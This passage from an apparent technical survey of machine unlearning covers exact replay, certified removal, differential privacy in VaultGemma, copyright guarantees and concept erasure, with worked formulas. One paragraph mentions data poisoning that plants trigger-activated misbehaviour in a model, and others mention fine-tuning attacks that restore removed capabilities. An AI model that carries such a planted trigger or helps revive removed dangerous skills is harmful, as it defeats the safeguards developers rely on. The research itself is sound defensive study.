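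*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that keeps a single model and logs the order of the documents, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights changed during training. When a deletion request arrives, the system loads a checkpoint from before the first use of any deleted document. It repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted document with a dummy text that has no influence on the weights.

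The replayed model matched a separate run of the same modified training bit for bit. This held for all 2.8 billion numbers in a model called Pythia with a random 5 per cent of the documents deleted, and for a smaller Llama model with 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples deleted. In both cases Abdullah X started from an existing model and logged only the further training. Deleting something from the original training would have required logs from the beginning. The match also depends on fixed software and a single graphics processor, whereas companies train large models on thousands of processors.

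Deleting scattered documents requires a lot of retraining here, too. If *k* documents lie at random points in the training order, the first comes on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, so deleting 99 documents means repeating about 99 per cent of the training. Abdullah X says the results don't show that deletion takes little compute.

### The four approaches compared

Exact deletion of either kind removes a capability no better than filtering out the same documents before training, because other documents may still teach it. It does let the developer choose the documents after training. The other approaches have been tested more directly against people trying to restore a capability, though on models much smaller than the leading ones.

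| Approach | Best evidence | Cost | Effect on other abilities | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resisted 305 million tokens of retraining at 6.9 billion parameters | Classifying the training data, plus a new model for each change of target | No measured loss outside biology in *Deep Ignorance*; token filtering slightly weakened neighbouring subjects | Missed passages, and information in the prompt |
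| Localisation | As resistant as strict filtering at 254 million parameters; a weaker attack on models of up to 5 billion | 5 to 6 per cent more computation for selective masking | Small general loss, but larger in the original method | Developer must choose the subject before training |
| Distillation | Close to perfect filtering at about 100 million parameters | 60 to 80 per cent of the steps of retraining at the strongest setting | General knowledge score 4.88 per cent lower in Gemma 2 | Depends on the teacher; modest results on a realistic model |
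| Exact deletion | Replay matched bit for bit at 2.8 billion parameters | Logs and checkpoints, and almost full retraining for scattered documents | Replay loses what the deleted documents taught; small shards weaken the whole model | Other documents may teach the capability |

Filtering has the strongest evidence for open-weight models. Localisation looks better where labels are poor, or where a company wants to sell the full model to some customers and a restricted version to others. Distillation is the only one of the four methods that can start from a finished model whose developer made no preparations and can't label the whole training set.

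### What developers have reported

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) says that removing a dangerous capability entirely "has so far remained elusive technically" and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

Leading developers report filtering their training data. Shilov and colleagues cite statements from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in August 2025 and found that none included precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged success. Outsiders can learn something about the training data from such statements. To support a claim that the capability is gone, a developer would also have to publish the results of trying to restore it.

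Some developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes two released examples. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. The paper treats it as an open question whether the results from language models apply to models of biological sequences. To investigate, the researchers trained protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees, then measured how much computation fine-tuning needed to restore the missing ability.

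## Certified unlearning of training data

Replaying a training run without the deleted documents produces exactly the model a developer wants, but it can take almost as long as the original training. In certified unlearning, the developer instead adjusts the trained model, usually with random noise, and proves that the result is statistically close to a model trained without those documents.

### The definition

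Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, took the inequality from differential privacy and changed what it compares. Let *A* be a training algorithm, *D* a dataset, *x* the record to delete and *M* the removal procedure. *M* achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *x*) ∈ *S*] + δ

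and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The left side describes the model after removal, and the right side describes the reference model.

Differential privacy compares *A*(*D*) with *A*(*D* ∖ *x*) directly, before any deletion request. If the training algorithm is differentially private, the developer can therefore answer a request by doing nothing. But such training has to limit the influence of every record, including those whose owners never object, and this usually makes the model much less accurate. Certified removal allows a record to have a large influence as long as the developer can undo it. A nearest-neighbour classifier is an extreme case. It stores its training records and labels a new case by finding the most similar ones. It isn't differentially private, but deleting a record from the store removes it perfectly, with ε = 0.

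Certified unlearning requires noise as well as weights close to those of the reference model, because a small remaining difference can reveal that a record was used in training. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own feature. The weight on that feature is nonzero if the record was used in training and zero otherwise. If a procedure shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the reference, but anyone who sees that weight can tell that the record was used.

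### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear models. Training finds the weights **w**\* at which the total loss is lowest, so the gradients of all the records (and of a penalty on large weights) add up to zero. Deleting a record upsets this balance. If Δ is the deleted record's gradient, including its share of the penalty, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, one step of Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies:

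**w**⁻ = **w**\* + *H*⁻¹Δ.

When the loss is squared error, the step lands exactly on the minimum. The earlier example of the attack on linear regression had four employees, with 0, 2, 4 and 6 years' experience, and a fitted line of slope 3.5 and intercept 18. The line predicts a salary of 39 for the last employee, who earned 42, so removing that employee gives Δ = −3 × (6, 1) = (−18, −3). For the other three employees, *H* has rows (20, 6) and (6, 3), which gives *H*⁻¹Δ = (−1.5, 2). The new slope is 2 and the new intercept is 20, just as if the developer had retrained. This removal has ε = 0, but the certificate covers only the new version on its own, so someone with both versions of the model could still work out the deleted salary.

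For other losses, such as the one used in logistic regression to predict yes-or-no outcomes, the step misses the minimum slightly. A small gradient is left over, and its direction may reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random term **b** · **w** to the loss during the original training. A model with a small leftover gradient is then the exact solution to a problem with a slightly different **b**, and an outsider who doesn't know **b** can't easily tell the difference. If the leftover gradient has length at most *r* and each entry of **b** comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds when

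σ = *cr*/ε and δ = 1.5 × e^(−*c*²/2).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, *c* is about 4.4, so σ must be about 4.4 times the largest leftover gradient. Every deletion adds to the leftover gradient, so σ limits how much can accumulate. The developer keeps a running total and retrains from scratch when it reaches the limit. In the worst case, the total grows in proportion to the number of records if they are deleted one at a time, but with the square of that number if they are deleted in one batch, because a batch uses a cruder estimate of the curvature.

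In their largest test, Guo and colleagues classified a million photographs of scenes. A network trained on other pictures, which they treated as public, converted each photograph into a list of features, and only the linear classifiers that used these features needed a certificate. Preparing for deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. They could then remove more than 10,000 photographs at ε = 1 before retraining, and each removal took about half a second instead of two minutes. In a test on handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove because they had influenced the weights most.

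The method relies on a *convex* loss, which is shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. A neural network's loss isn't convex when all its layers are trained.

### How many records a model can forget

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, introduced *deletion capacity*, the largest number of records that a method can delete while keeping both its guarantee and a set level of accuracy on new data. For convex losses, their method can delete on the order of *n*/*d*^(1/4) records, where *n* is the number of training records and *d* the number of weights. Differentially private training guarantees only about *n*/*d*^(1/2) in general. With a million records and 10,000 weights, their method can delete roughly 100,000 records and differentially private training 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning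 via Differential Privacy*, later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on deletion capacity for methods based on differential privacy.

*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues that limits every method's deletion capacity on some convex problems, even if the method can use all the retained records. Full retraining is one such method, so the limit can't be due to poor approximation. If enough well-chosen records are deleted, the rest no longer contain enough information to train an accurate model.

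Deletion capacity doesn't account for computing time, and by this measure no method beats retraining from scratch. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) therefore adds a *computational* deletion capacity, the number of records that a method can delete within a fixed amount of computation. Used alone, this measure would give the best score to a model that didn't depend on its training data, however poorly it performed.

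### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a method that works for any loss. It first shortens the trained model's list of weights, treated as a vector, to length *C*₀ if it is longer than that. Then it repeats the step

**x**ₜ₊₁ = **x**ₜ − γ(clip(**g**ₜ) + λ**x**ₜ) + noise.

Here **g**ₜ is the gradient on some of the retained data, "clip" shortens it to length *C*₁ if it is longer, γ is the learning rate, and λ controls how strongly the weights shrink towards zero. The method draws fresh normal noise, with standard deviation σ, for every weight at every step. None of these steps uses the forget set, so it affects the result only through the starting weights.

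To see why the starting point fades, compare two runs, one that starts from the original model and one that starts from the reference model. After the first clipping they are at most 2*C*₀ apart. At each step, the pull towards zero multiplies the gap by 1 − γλ, while the two gradients can widen it by at most 2γ*C*₁. Leaving out the noise, the gap after *T* steps is at most

2*C*₀(1 − γλ)^*T* + (2*C*₁/λ) × (1 − (1 − γλ)^*T*).

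The first term comes from the starting points and shrinks exponentially. The noise has to hide what is left. Hiding a shift of length *a* causes a privacy loss proportional to *a*²/σ², so hiding a large shift in small portions loses less privacy than hiding it all at once. For the same σ, a single shift of 10 causes a loss of 100 units, whereas ten shifts of 1 cause a total loss of 10.

Without the pull towards zero (λ = 0), the noise must satisfy

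σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (*C*₀ + γ*C*₁*T*)² / (ε²*T*),

which is smallest when *T* = *C*₀/(γ*C*₁). If *C*₀ is 20, *C*₁ is 10 and γ is 0.01, the best number of steps is 200. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise at each step then has about a seventh of the standard deviation that the developer would need to hide everything at once. The noise from all 200 steps adds up to more, not less, but training can repair some of the damage between steps.

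The proof compares the treated model with a reference model that has gone through the same noisy steps, so it would still hold if the noise ruined both models. The developer can then fine-tune on the retained data without noise, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because it uses nothing from the forget set.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, using a network with 20,000 weights. They deleted a random tenth of the training pictures and needed fewer than 100 noisy steps to meet the unlearning guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These steps destroyed most of the network's accuracy, but fine-tuning quickly restored it. Reaching 40 per cent accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch, and reaching 50 per cent took 23, compared with 30. Both scores are low for CIFAR-10, and the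 saving shrank as the target rose.

Attaching a small three-layer network to a larger one trained on public pictures, and unlearning only the small part, gave better accuracy. This setup reached 85 per cent in 9 passes, about 10 per cent faster than retraining. On a version of the task with 100 kinds of object, it reached 60 per cent in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never got above 20 per cent on that task, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, because it had to protect the whole forget set as one group.

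### The collapse in larger networks

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to all the weights of ViT-Tiny, a small image model with several million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

The number of weights explains much of this. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of *d* weights has a length of about σ√*d*, which is 141σ for 20,000 weights and about 2,200σ for five million. The clipped gradient is never longer than *C*₁, so in a large network the noise overwhelms the gradient. Dolgova and Stich also show that taking more steps can't reduce σ below a certain level. They derive this limit from Koloskova and colleagues' method of proof, so another proof or algorithm might need less noise.

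Their remedy is to divide the weights into *k* blocks and treat one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each weight in the active block gets about as much noise as before, but the total length of the noise at any step falls by a factor of √*k*, so with four blocks it is half as long. The privacy losses from the blocks add up, so each block is allowed only a share of the total permitted loss. They treat every block because traces of the forget set could be anywhere in the weights.

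They also dropped the initial clipping. Instead of allowing for any two starting points up to 2*C*₀ apart, they use an estimate of how far the original model really is from the reference model. This distance, Δ(ρ), satisfies

Pr[‖original − reference‖ ≤ Δ(ρ)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

To estimate it, they trained ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same random seeds and data order, but one was trained without a forget set of the same kind. They then chose a cautious estimate, such as a high quantile of the distances between paired models.

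The certificate holds only if this estimate of the distance is high enough. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, a standard calculation can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 26 per cent, far higher than the δ of 10⁻⁵ used in the tests. Dolgova and Stich present the guarantee as conditional on the distance. If later evidence shows that the estimate was too low, the developer can recalculate ε without repeating the run. Theory provides a bound on the distance for some simpler kinds of training, but no general formula covers modern networks.

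Given the same estimated distance, the block method worked much better than ordinary noisy fine-tuning. When Dolgova and Stich deleted a whole class of CIFAR-10 pictures, the block method reached 83.4 per cent test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1 per cent in 46 minutes. The 0.85 minutes can't include the paired training runs used to estimate the distance. Those runs would take far more computation than a single retraining, so the method saves computation only if the developer can use the same estimate for many deletions.

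### Why a certificate for every start is expensive

Dolgova and Stich had a more basic reason to abandon the original clipping. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning, followed by some ordinary fine-tuning, turns the trained model into an accurate unlearned model in *T* steps, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. The original guarantee covers every pair of starting points, including a model with random weights. Started from random weights, the procedure can therefore fail with a probability of at most

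e^ε × 0.01 + 2δ,

or about 2.7 per cent when ε = 1. But a procedure that turns random weights into an accurate model in *T* steps is a way of training from scratch in *T* steps. The unlearning can't then be much faster than the fastest possible retraining.

The argument assumes that *T* is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the weights. It also assumes that retraining with a 2.7 per cent chance of failure takes about as long as retraining with a 1 per cent chance. Because this needn't be true for every model, Dolgova and Stich describe the result as a tension rather than a strict impossibility. The result also doesn't apply to every certificate, since the definition of certified unlearning requires closeness only to the reference model. Their distance estimate uses this.

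The argument casts some doubt on the savings in the earlier experiments. Koloskova and colleagues' certificate holds for any starting weights, so the same procedure should do almost as well from random ones. Much of its advantage over ordinary retraining may therefore come from how it trains, and little from what the old model had learned.

### The order of training

All these guarantees compare the unlearned model with one trained in the same way without the forget set. For a language model, "the same way" has to include the order of training stages, such as general pretraining, training to follow instructions and training to refuse harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from the same datasets in different orders and then undergo the same unlearning.

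In linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, gradient ascent on the forget set provably drives apart two models that start with different errors on it. Each step moves a model away from the forget set in proportion to its current errors there, so the gap between the two models grows by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.1, fifty steps multiply the gap by 117. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can still match any single reference model.

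Yu and colleagues saw a similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, then tried to remove the one that taught it to refuse harmful requests. They varied only that dataset's position in the training order. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the dataset had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last.

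The theorem covers methods that use only gradients from the forget set. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude certified procedures and methods that use retained data. One could also argue that each training order should have its own reference model, so two different outcomes might both be right. Defining the reference would then require knowing the training order, which people who download an open-weight model often don't know.

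### Unlearning without the retained data

Noisy fine-tuning and the Newton step both use the retained data, which a developer may no longer have. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) explains why a method that uses only the model and the forget set can fail. For example, a learner might take positive examples on a line and store only the leftmost one. A dataset with positive examples at 5, 6 and 9 and another with examples at 5, 8 and 9 would then both produce the model "5". If someone asks to delete the example at 5, the correct model is "6" for the first dataset and "8" for the second, but the unlearning method has the same information in both cases and can't determine which is correct.

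The learner could avoid this by storing more of its data. Radić and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much it must store, measured by the mutual information between the model and the dataset. With *n* examples drawn from *N* possible positions, the ordinary learner stores about log(*N*/*n*) bits of information about its data. To support up to *m* deletions, it needs on the order of *m* × log(*N*/*n*) bits. For a million positions, a thousand examples and a hundred deletions, the requirement rises from about 10 bits to roughly 1,000, ignoring constants. A model built for this kind of unlearning may have to memorise its training records, which is a problem if the purpose of unlearning is privacy.

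*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing data with a similar dataset. It carries out the Newton step with this dataset and adds more noise the less the dataset resembles the original. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also requires the exact statistical distance between the two datasets, but in practice this distance has to be estimated, which weakens the guarantee.

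### A stricter test

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, *computational unlearning*, modelled on how cryptographers test encryption. An adversary chooses the training data, sees the trained model and picks the forget set. The adversary then receives two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and must tell which is which. The method passes if no adversary with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than random guessing.

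The attack was tested on image models, including some treated with *certified deep unlearning*, a 2024 method that extends the Newton step to neural networks. The adversary measured how closely each model's answers on the forgotten pictures resembled the original model's. With 1,000 pictures deleted, it identified the certified model every time, at every noise level tested.

This doesn't by itself refute the certificate. Even with a negligible δ, a certificate with ε = 1 allows someone who sees only the two final models to guess correctly up to 73 per cent of the time. The adversary here also has the original model, which the usual definition of certified removal doesn't allow for. Any unlearning method without randomness of its own fails the test because the adversary can run it on the original model and see which candidate matches. Noisy fine-tuning with the original clipping is less exposed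 because it draws fresh noise and its guarantee holds for every starting model, including one the adversary knows.

Differential privacy can pass the stricter test, but only if ε and δ are practically zero. The adversary may ask to delete the entire training set, and if the model's answers must barely change even then, they can hardly be better than an untrained model's. Brimhall and colleagues prove this only for systems that add noise to a model's answers. They note that it doesn't necessarily apply when the noise is added during training.

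The test is stricter than many uses require. Someone who wants their medical record removed from a model may not care whether an expert with the old version can tell that something was deleted. But the test does show that a certificate with an ordinary ε is much weaker than "as if it had never seen the data" suggests.

### Why the weights prove nothing

An auditor can't confirm from a published model's weights that the developer has unlearned someone's record. Each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch of records, and a different batch can have almost the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a dishonest developer can exploit this to *forge* a training history that omits the deleted record, by choosing batches of retained records that lead to practically the same weights as training with it.

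The paper suggests restricting the training process to make forgeries harder to find. A certificate, like differential privacy, is a property of a procedure and not of any one result, so an auditor has to check that the developer followed the procedure. Detailed training logs can help if the auditor can trust them.

### The largest certified deletions

The experiments described above give some idea of how large a network certified unlearning can handle. The largest network Dolgova and Stich tested, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights.

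| Method | What it unlearned | Forget set | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | Linear classifiers on features from a public network | More than 10,000 of a million pictures | Convex loss |
| Noisy fine-tuning | A whole network of 20,000 weights, or a small network on public features | A random 10 per cent of the pictures | Network small enough to recover from the noise |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | Whole image networks of up to about 11 million weights | A random 10 per cent, or one class in ten | Distance to the reference model, estimated from ten pairs |

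Certified deep unlearning has also handled networks of this size, but Koloskova and colleagues point out that it assumes a smooth loss, a unique best model, and a known value for the loss's smallest curvature at that model. Practical networks don't meet these conditions.

Work in 2026 has extended the theory of certified unlearning more than its scale. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn a series of tasks, and finds that preserving earlier tasks can conflict with certified deletion. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) samples prompts and images to estimate how often a forgotten concept still appears, allowing for sampling error and mistakes by the classifiers that check the results. Its certificate bounds the model's output under a particular attack, not the influence of the training data.

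The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet scaled up the formal tools that work on small models and validated them on language models. Even a language model with a billion parameters is about 90 times the size of ResNet-18. Exact replay has reached 2.8 billion parameters, but only for further training that the developer had logged from the start.

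## Whether a formal guarantee can cover a capability

Certified unlearning is not yet available for language models, but a related guarantee, differential privacy, is. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. A language model's size alone therefore doesn't rule out a formal guarantee about its training records, but this leaves open whether such a guarantee can cover a capability.

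### From one record to many

VaultGemma was trained on text split into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. At each step, the training program limited each sequence's influence and added random noise to the update. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any one sequence.

Even for one sequence, this limit allows a large effect. Suppose a model trained without a certain sequence can only guess at a question with four options, so it is wrong 75 per cent of the time. Training on the sequence can divide that figure by at most e², or about 7.4, which would reduce it to about 10 per cent. In the worst case, one sequence could therefore raise the chance of a correct answer from 25 to about 90 per cent, though the usual effect is far smaller.

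A capability normally depends on many sequences, and the guarantee weakens quickly as their number grows. The group-privacy formula gives ε = 22 and δ = 0.06 for 11 sequences. δ rises to 0.46 for 12 sequences and to 3.4 for 13, and a δ above 1 rules nothing out. (A simpler but looser version of the formula, *k* × e^(*k*ε) × δ, already passes 1 at 11 sequences.) A single article can exceed the 12-sequence limit, because Google's training mixture included some documents up to seven times and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. An article of 1,500 words fills about two sequences, so seven copies fill about 14.

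The formula holds for every differentially private procedure, so its bound is looser than necessary for most of them. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gives the exact guarantee for groups under the kind of noisy training that VaultGemma used. In the paper's example, a small image classifier, ε grew almost in proportion to group size, whereas under the general formula it grew exponentially.

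VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough estimate of the same kind. A standard approximation treats the whole training run as one noisy measurement, which *k* sequences shift by

μ = *k* × *q* × √(*T* × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

standard deviations. Here *T* is the number of updates (100,000), σ is the noise relative to the largest influence of one sequence (0.614), and *q* is the chance that a given sequence enters a given update. Each update used about 518,000 of some 12.7 billion sequences, so *q* is about 0.00004 and μ is about 0.047*k*. Imagine an observer who starts with even odds and tries to tell whether the model trained on a particular set of sequences. The observer would be right at most about 51 per cent of the time for one sequence, 61 per cent for 12 and 99 per cent for 100. These are limits for the worst case, in which all the sequences push the weights in the same direction. Tighter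 accounting therefore moves the point at which protection runs out from about a dozen sequences to somewhere below a hundred, while a capability may rest on thousands.

A developer could choose a larger unit of protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes methods that protect all of one user's text together. By the same rough estimate, protecting every group of a thousand sequences as strongly as VaultGemma protects a group of about 20 would take some 20 times as much noise. The noise would also hide harmless subjects that few documents cover, because differential privacy doesn't distinguish between subjects. VaultGemma already shows a loss of this kind. It correctly answered 11.2 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3, a model of the same size that Google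 trained without differential privacy.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that although the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Tests of memorisation fit this description. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, including the second half of a cryptographic hash, which it could not have guessed. Gemma 2, a model twice as large that was trained on the same mixture without added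 noise, completed 10.9 per cent. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often the passages occur in VaultGemma's own training data, but their result is consistent with the guarantee, which was never meant to protect repeated text.

### What the reference model can still do

Now suppose that a developer overcomes the problem of numbers and certifies the removal of every document on a chosen list, however long. The certificate covers anything that someone later does with the model, including fine-tuning it, because further processing can't weaken the guarantee. For any test of the capability, with or without an attempt to restore it first,

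Pr[unlearned model passes] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model passes] + δ.

If the reference model passes 1 per cent of the time after a given attack, and ε is 1, the unlearned model passes at most about 2.7 per cent of the time. This guarantee covers a capability, but it depends on the reference model failing, which the certificate doesn't establish. If other documents teach the same skill, the reference model will pass and so may the unlearned one. An example is the model that recognised person 208 without training on any pictures of that person.

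Yoon and colleagues define unlearning as matching the reference model, even where that removes a useful skill or leaves a dangerous one in place. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill may therefore have to depart from the reference model deliberately and lose the formal guarantee.

The two aims coincide when all of a behaviour's causes lie in known documents. Yoon and colleagues discuss *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. A model trained without those examples should lack the behaviour, so a guarantee about the data would be enough. Few capabilities have such a clear source. Yoon and colleagues also cite evidence that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove even the effects of poisoning.

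### Staying close to a safe model's outputs

A guarantee can also concern what a model produces instead of what it learned from. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one for copyright, called *near access-freeness*. For each copyrighted work *C*, let safe_*C* be a model trained without access to it. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every work *C* and every output *y* that *p* can produce,

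log₂(*p*(*y*|*x*) / safe_*C*(*y*|*x*)) ≤ *k*.

Any event, such as producing a close copy of *C*, is therefore at most 2^*k* times as likely under *p* as under the safe model. If *k* is 1 and the safe model would copy a poem by accident once in a trillion attempts, *p* would copy it at most twice in a trillion.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose the first model reproduces one song half the time, the second reproduces a different song half the time, and they otherwise behave alike. Each song has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model never reproduces either. Its other outputs are twice as likely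 as under either original model, so *k* is 1.

In principle, a developer could apply this to a dangerous subject by keeping all documents about the subject in one half. The combined model could then give dangerous answers at most 2^*k* times as often as a model that had never seen those documents. But sorting the documents is the same work as filtering them. If the developer can't sort them and the capability draws on *m* documents in unknown places, the developer must split the data into *m* + 1 portions to guarantee that one contains none of them. With thousands of such documents, each model would learn from a tiny fraction of the data.

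The guarantee also does not cover the weights. Vyas and colleagues note that a model whose weights encode its entire training set can satisfy their definition as long as it never produces the protected works. For an open-weight model, the guarantee therefore proves suppression rather than removal.

Even on a company's own servers, the protection weakens as users send more prompts. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can be *k*-near access-free for an arbitrarily small *k* and still let a user reconstruct its whole training set. Consider a model that replies to each prompt with a single digit, 0 or 1, and a safe model that picks the digit by a fair coin toss. With *k* = 0.1, the first model can give one digit with a probability of up to 53.6 per cent. If its replies to prompt number *i* favour the *i*th digit of the training data, a user can send that prompt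 5,000 times and be almost certain of the digit, as in the averaging attack on noisy tables.

Cohen also shows that the construction with two halves can fail on a single prompt. Suppose the training procedure stores each work under a short description of its ideas. When a user enters that description, one model always outputs the work, while the other outputs it with a tiny probability, among many alternatives. The work is the only output that both models can produce, so the combined model produces it every time. The bound on *k* for that prompt is then too large to offer any protection. Such a training procedure is contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

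His own alternative protects users who would be very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. He proves that differentially private training provides this protection, even over many prompts, when no more than one item in the training data derives from any copyrighted work. A developer might prepare such a dataset for songs or photographs. The condition does not hold for a capability, because many documents teach the same thing.

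### Erasing a concept from a representation

*Concept erasure* changes what a model computes internally, unlike near access-freeness. Each text produces an activation inside the model and has a label, such as whether the text is about virology. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest change to the activations that makes their covariance with the label zero.

The calculation is easiest when the activations have an average of zero and vary equally in all directions, without correlations. If **s** is a vector of length 1 that points from the average activation for other texts to the average for virology texts, the edited activation is

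**h**′ = **h** − (**s** · **h**)**s**.

This removes the part of the activation that lies along **s**. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering generative models away from a concept is this special case. In general, LEACE rescales the activations to meet the two conditions, removes the direction, and then undoes the rescaling.

Afterwards, the average activation is the same for both kinds of text. The guarantee, *linear guardedness*, is that no linear predictor of the label can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Because the average activations are equal, a linear predictor's average output is the same for both kinds of text. If the loss is convex, varying the output around this average cannot reduce the expected loss, so a constant output does at least as well.

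A nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a text is about virology exactly when the numbers are equal. The average is (0, 0) for both kinds of text, so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying the two numbers gives the label every time. A straight line can even classify three of the four combinations correctly, which the theorem allows because it covers convex losses, not accuracy.

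*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore includes nonlinear attackers in its tests. It also considers constraints that hold separately within each category of the model's task, since a concept that is undetectable overall can still be easy to detect within a subgroup. In the example, the second number reveals the label among texts whose first number is 1. Some newer methods aim for full statistical independence between the activations and the label, which would prevent any predictor from using the activations to infer the label on texts from the same distribution. A formula can achieve zero covariance exactly, but independence is much harder to establish from a sample of activations with thousands of dimensions.

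Even perfect independence from a label would not guarantee that a model lacks the related skill. A model might still hold many facts about viruses in its weights even if its activations at one layer contain no information about whether a text concerns virology. An adversary with those weights could also undo the edit or train the model to get around it, as happened with RMU, another method that alters activations. Concept erasure is better suited to narrower purposes, such as keeping a hiring system from using an applicant's sex.

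### Average closeness to an ideal classifier

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, return to likeness to a retrained model but measure it by behaviour. Their method applies to classifiers, which assign each input *x* to one of a fixed set of classes *y*. The developer fits two simple statistical models, called proxies, to the training data. One, *a*, describes all the data, and the other, *b*, describes the data without the forget set. If *f* is the trained classifier, the unlearned one is

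*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *f*(*y*|*x*) × (*b*(*y*|*x*)/*a*(*y*|*x*))^η,

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the classifier gives a picture a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat and 30 per cent of showing a dog. The proxies put the chance of a cat at 60 per cent with the forget set and 30 per cent without it. With η = 1, the cat's share becomes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the dog's 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525, which scale to 40 and 60 per cent.

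The guarantee uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. If *r* is the ideal classifier for the retained data, then

average *D*(*r*, *q*) ≤ average *D*(*r*, *f*),

provided that η stays below a maximum that the method calculates, and that *b* approximates *r* better on average than *a* does. Under these conditions, the correction leaves the classifier no further from the ideal than it started. A second theorem gives a tighter bound, which depends on how well the errors of the two proxies cancel and on the original classifier's own error. The developer can check only part of the condition on the proxies, using the retained data. If that check fails, the method makes no change.

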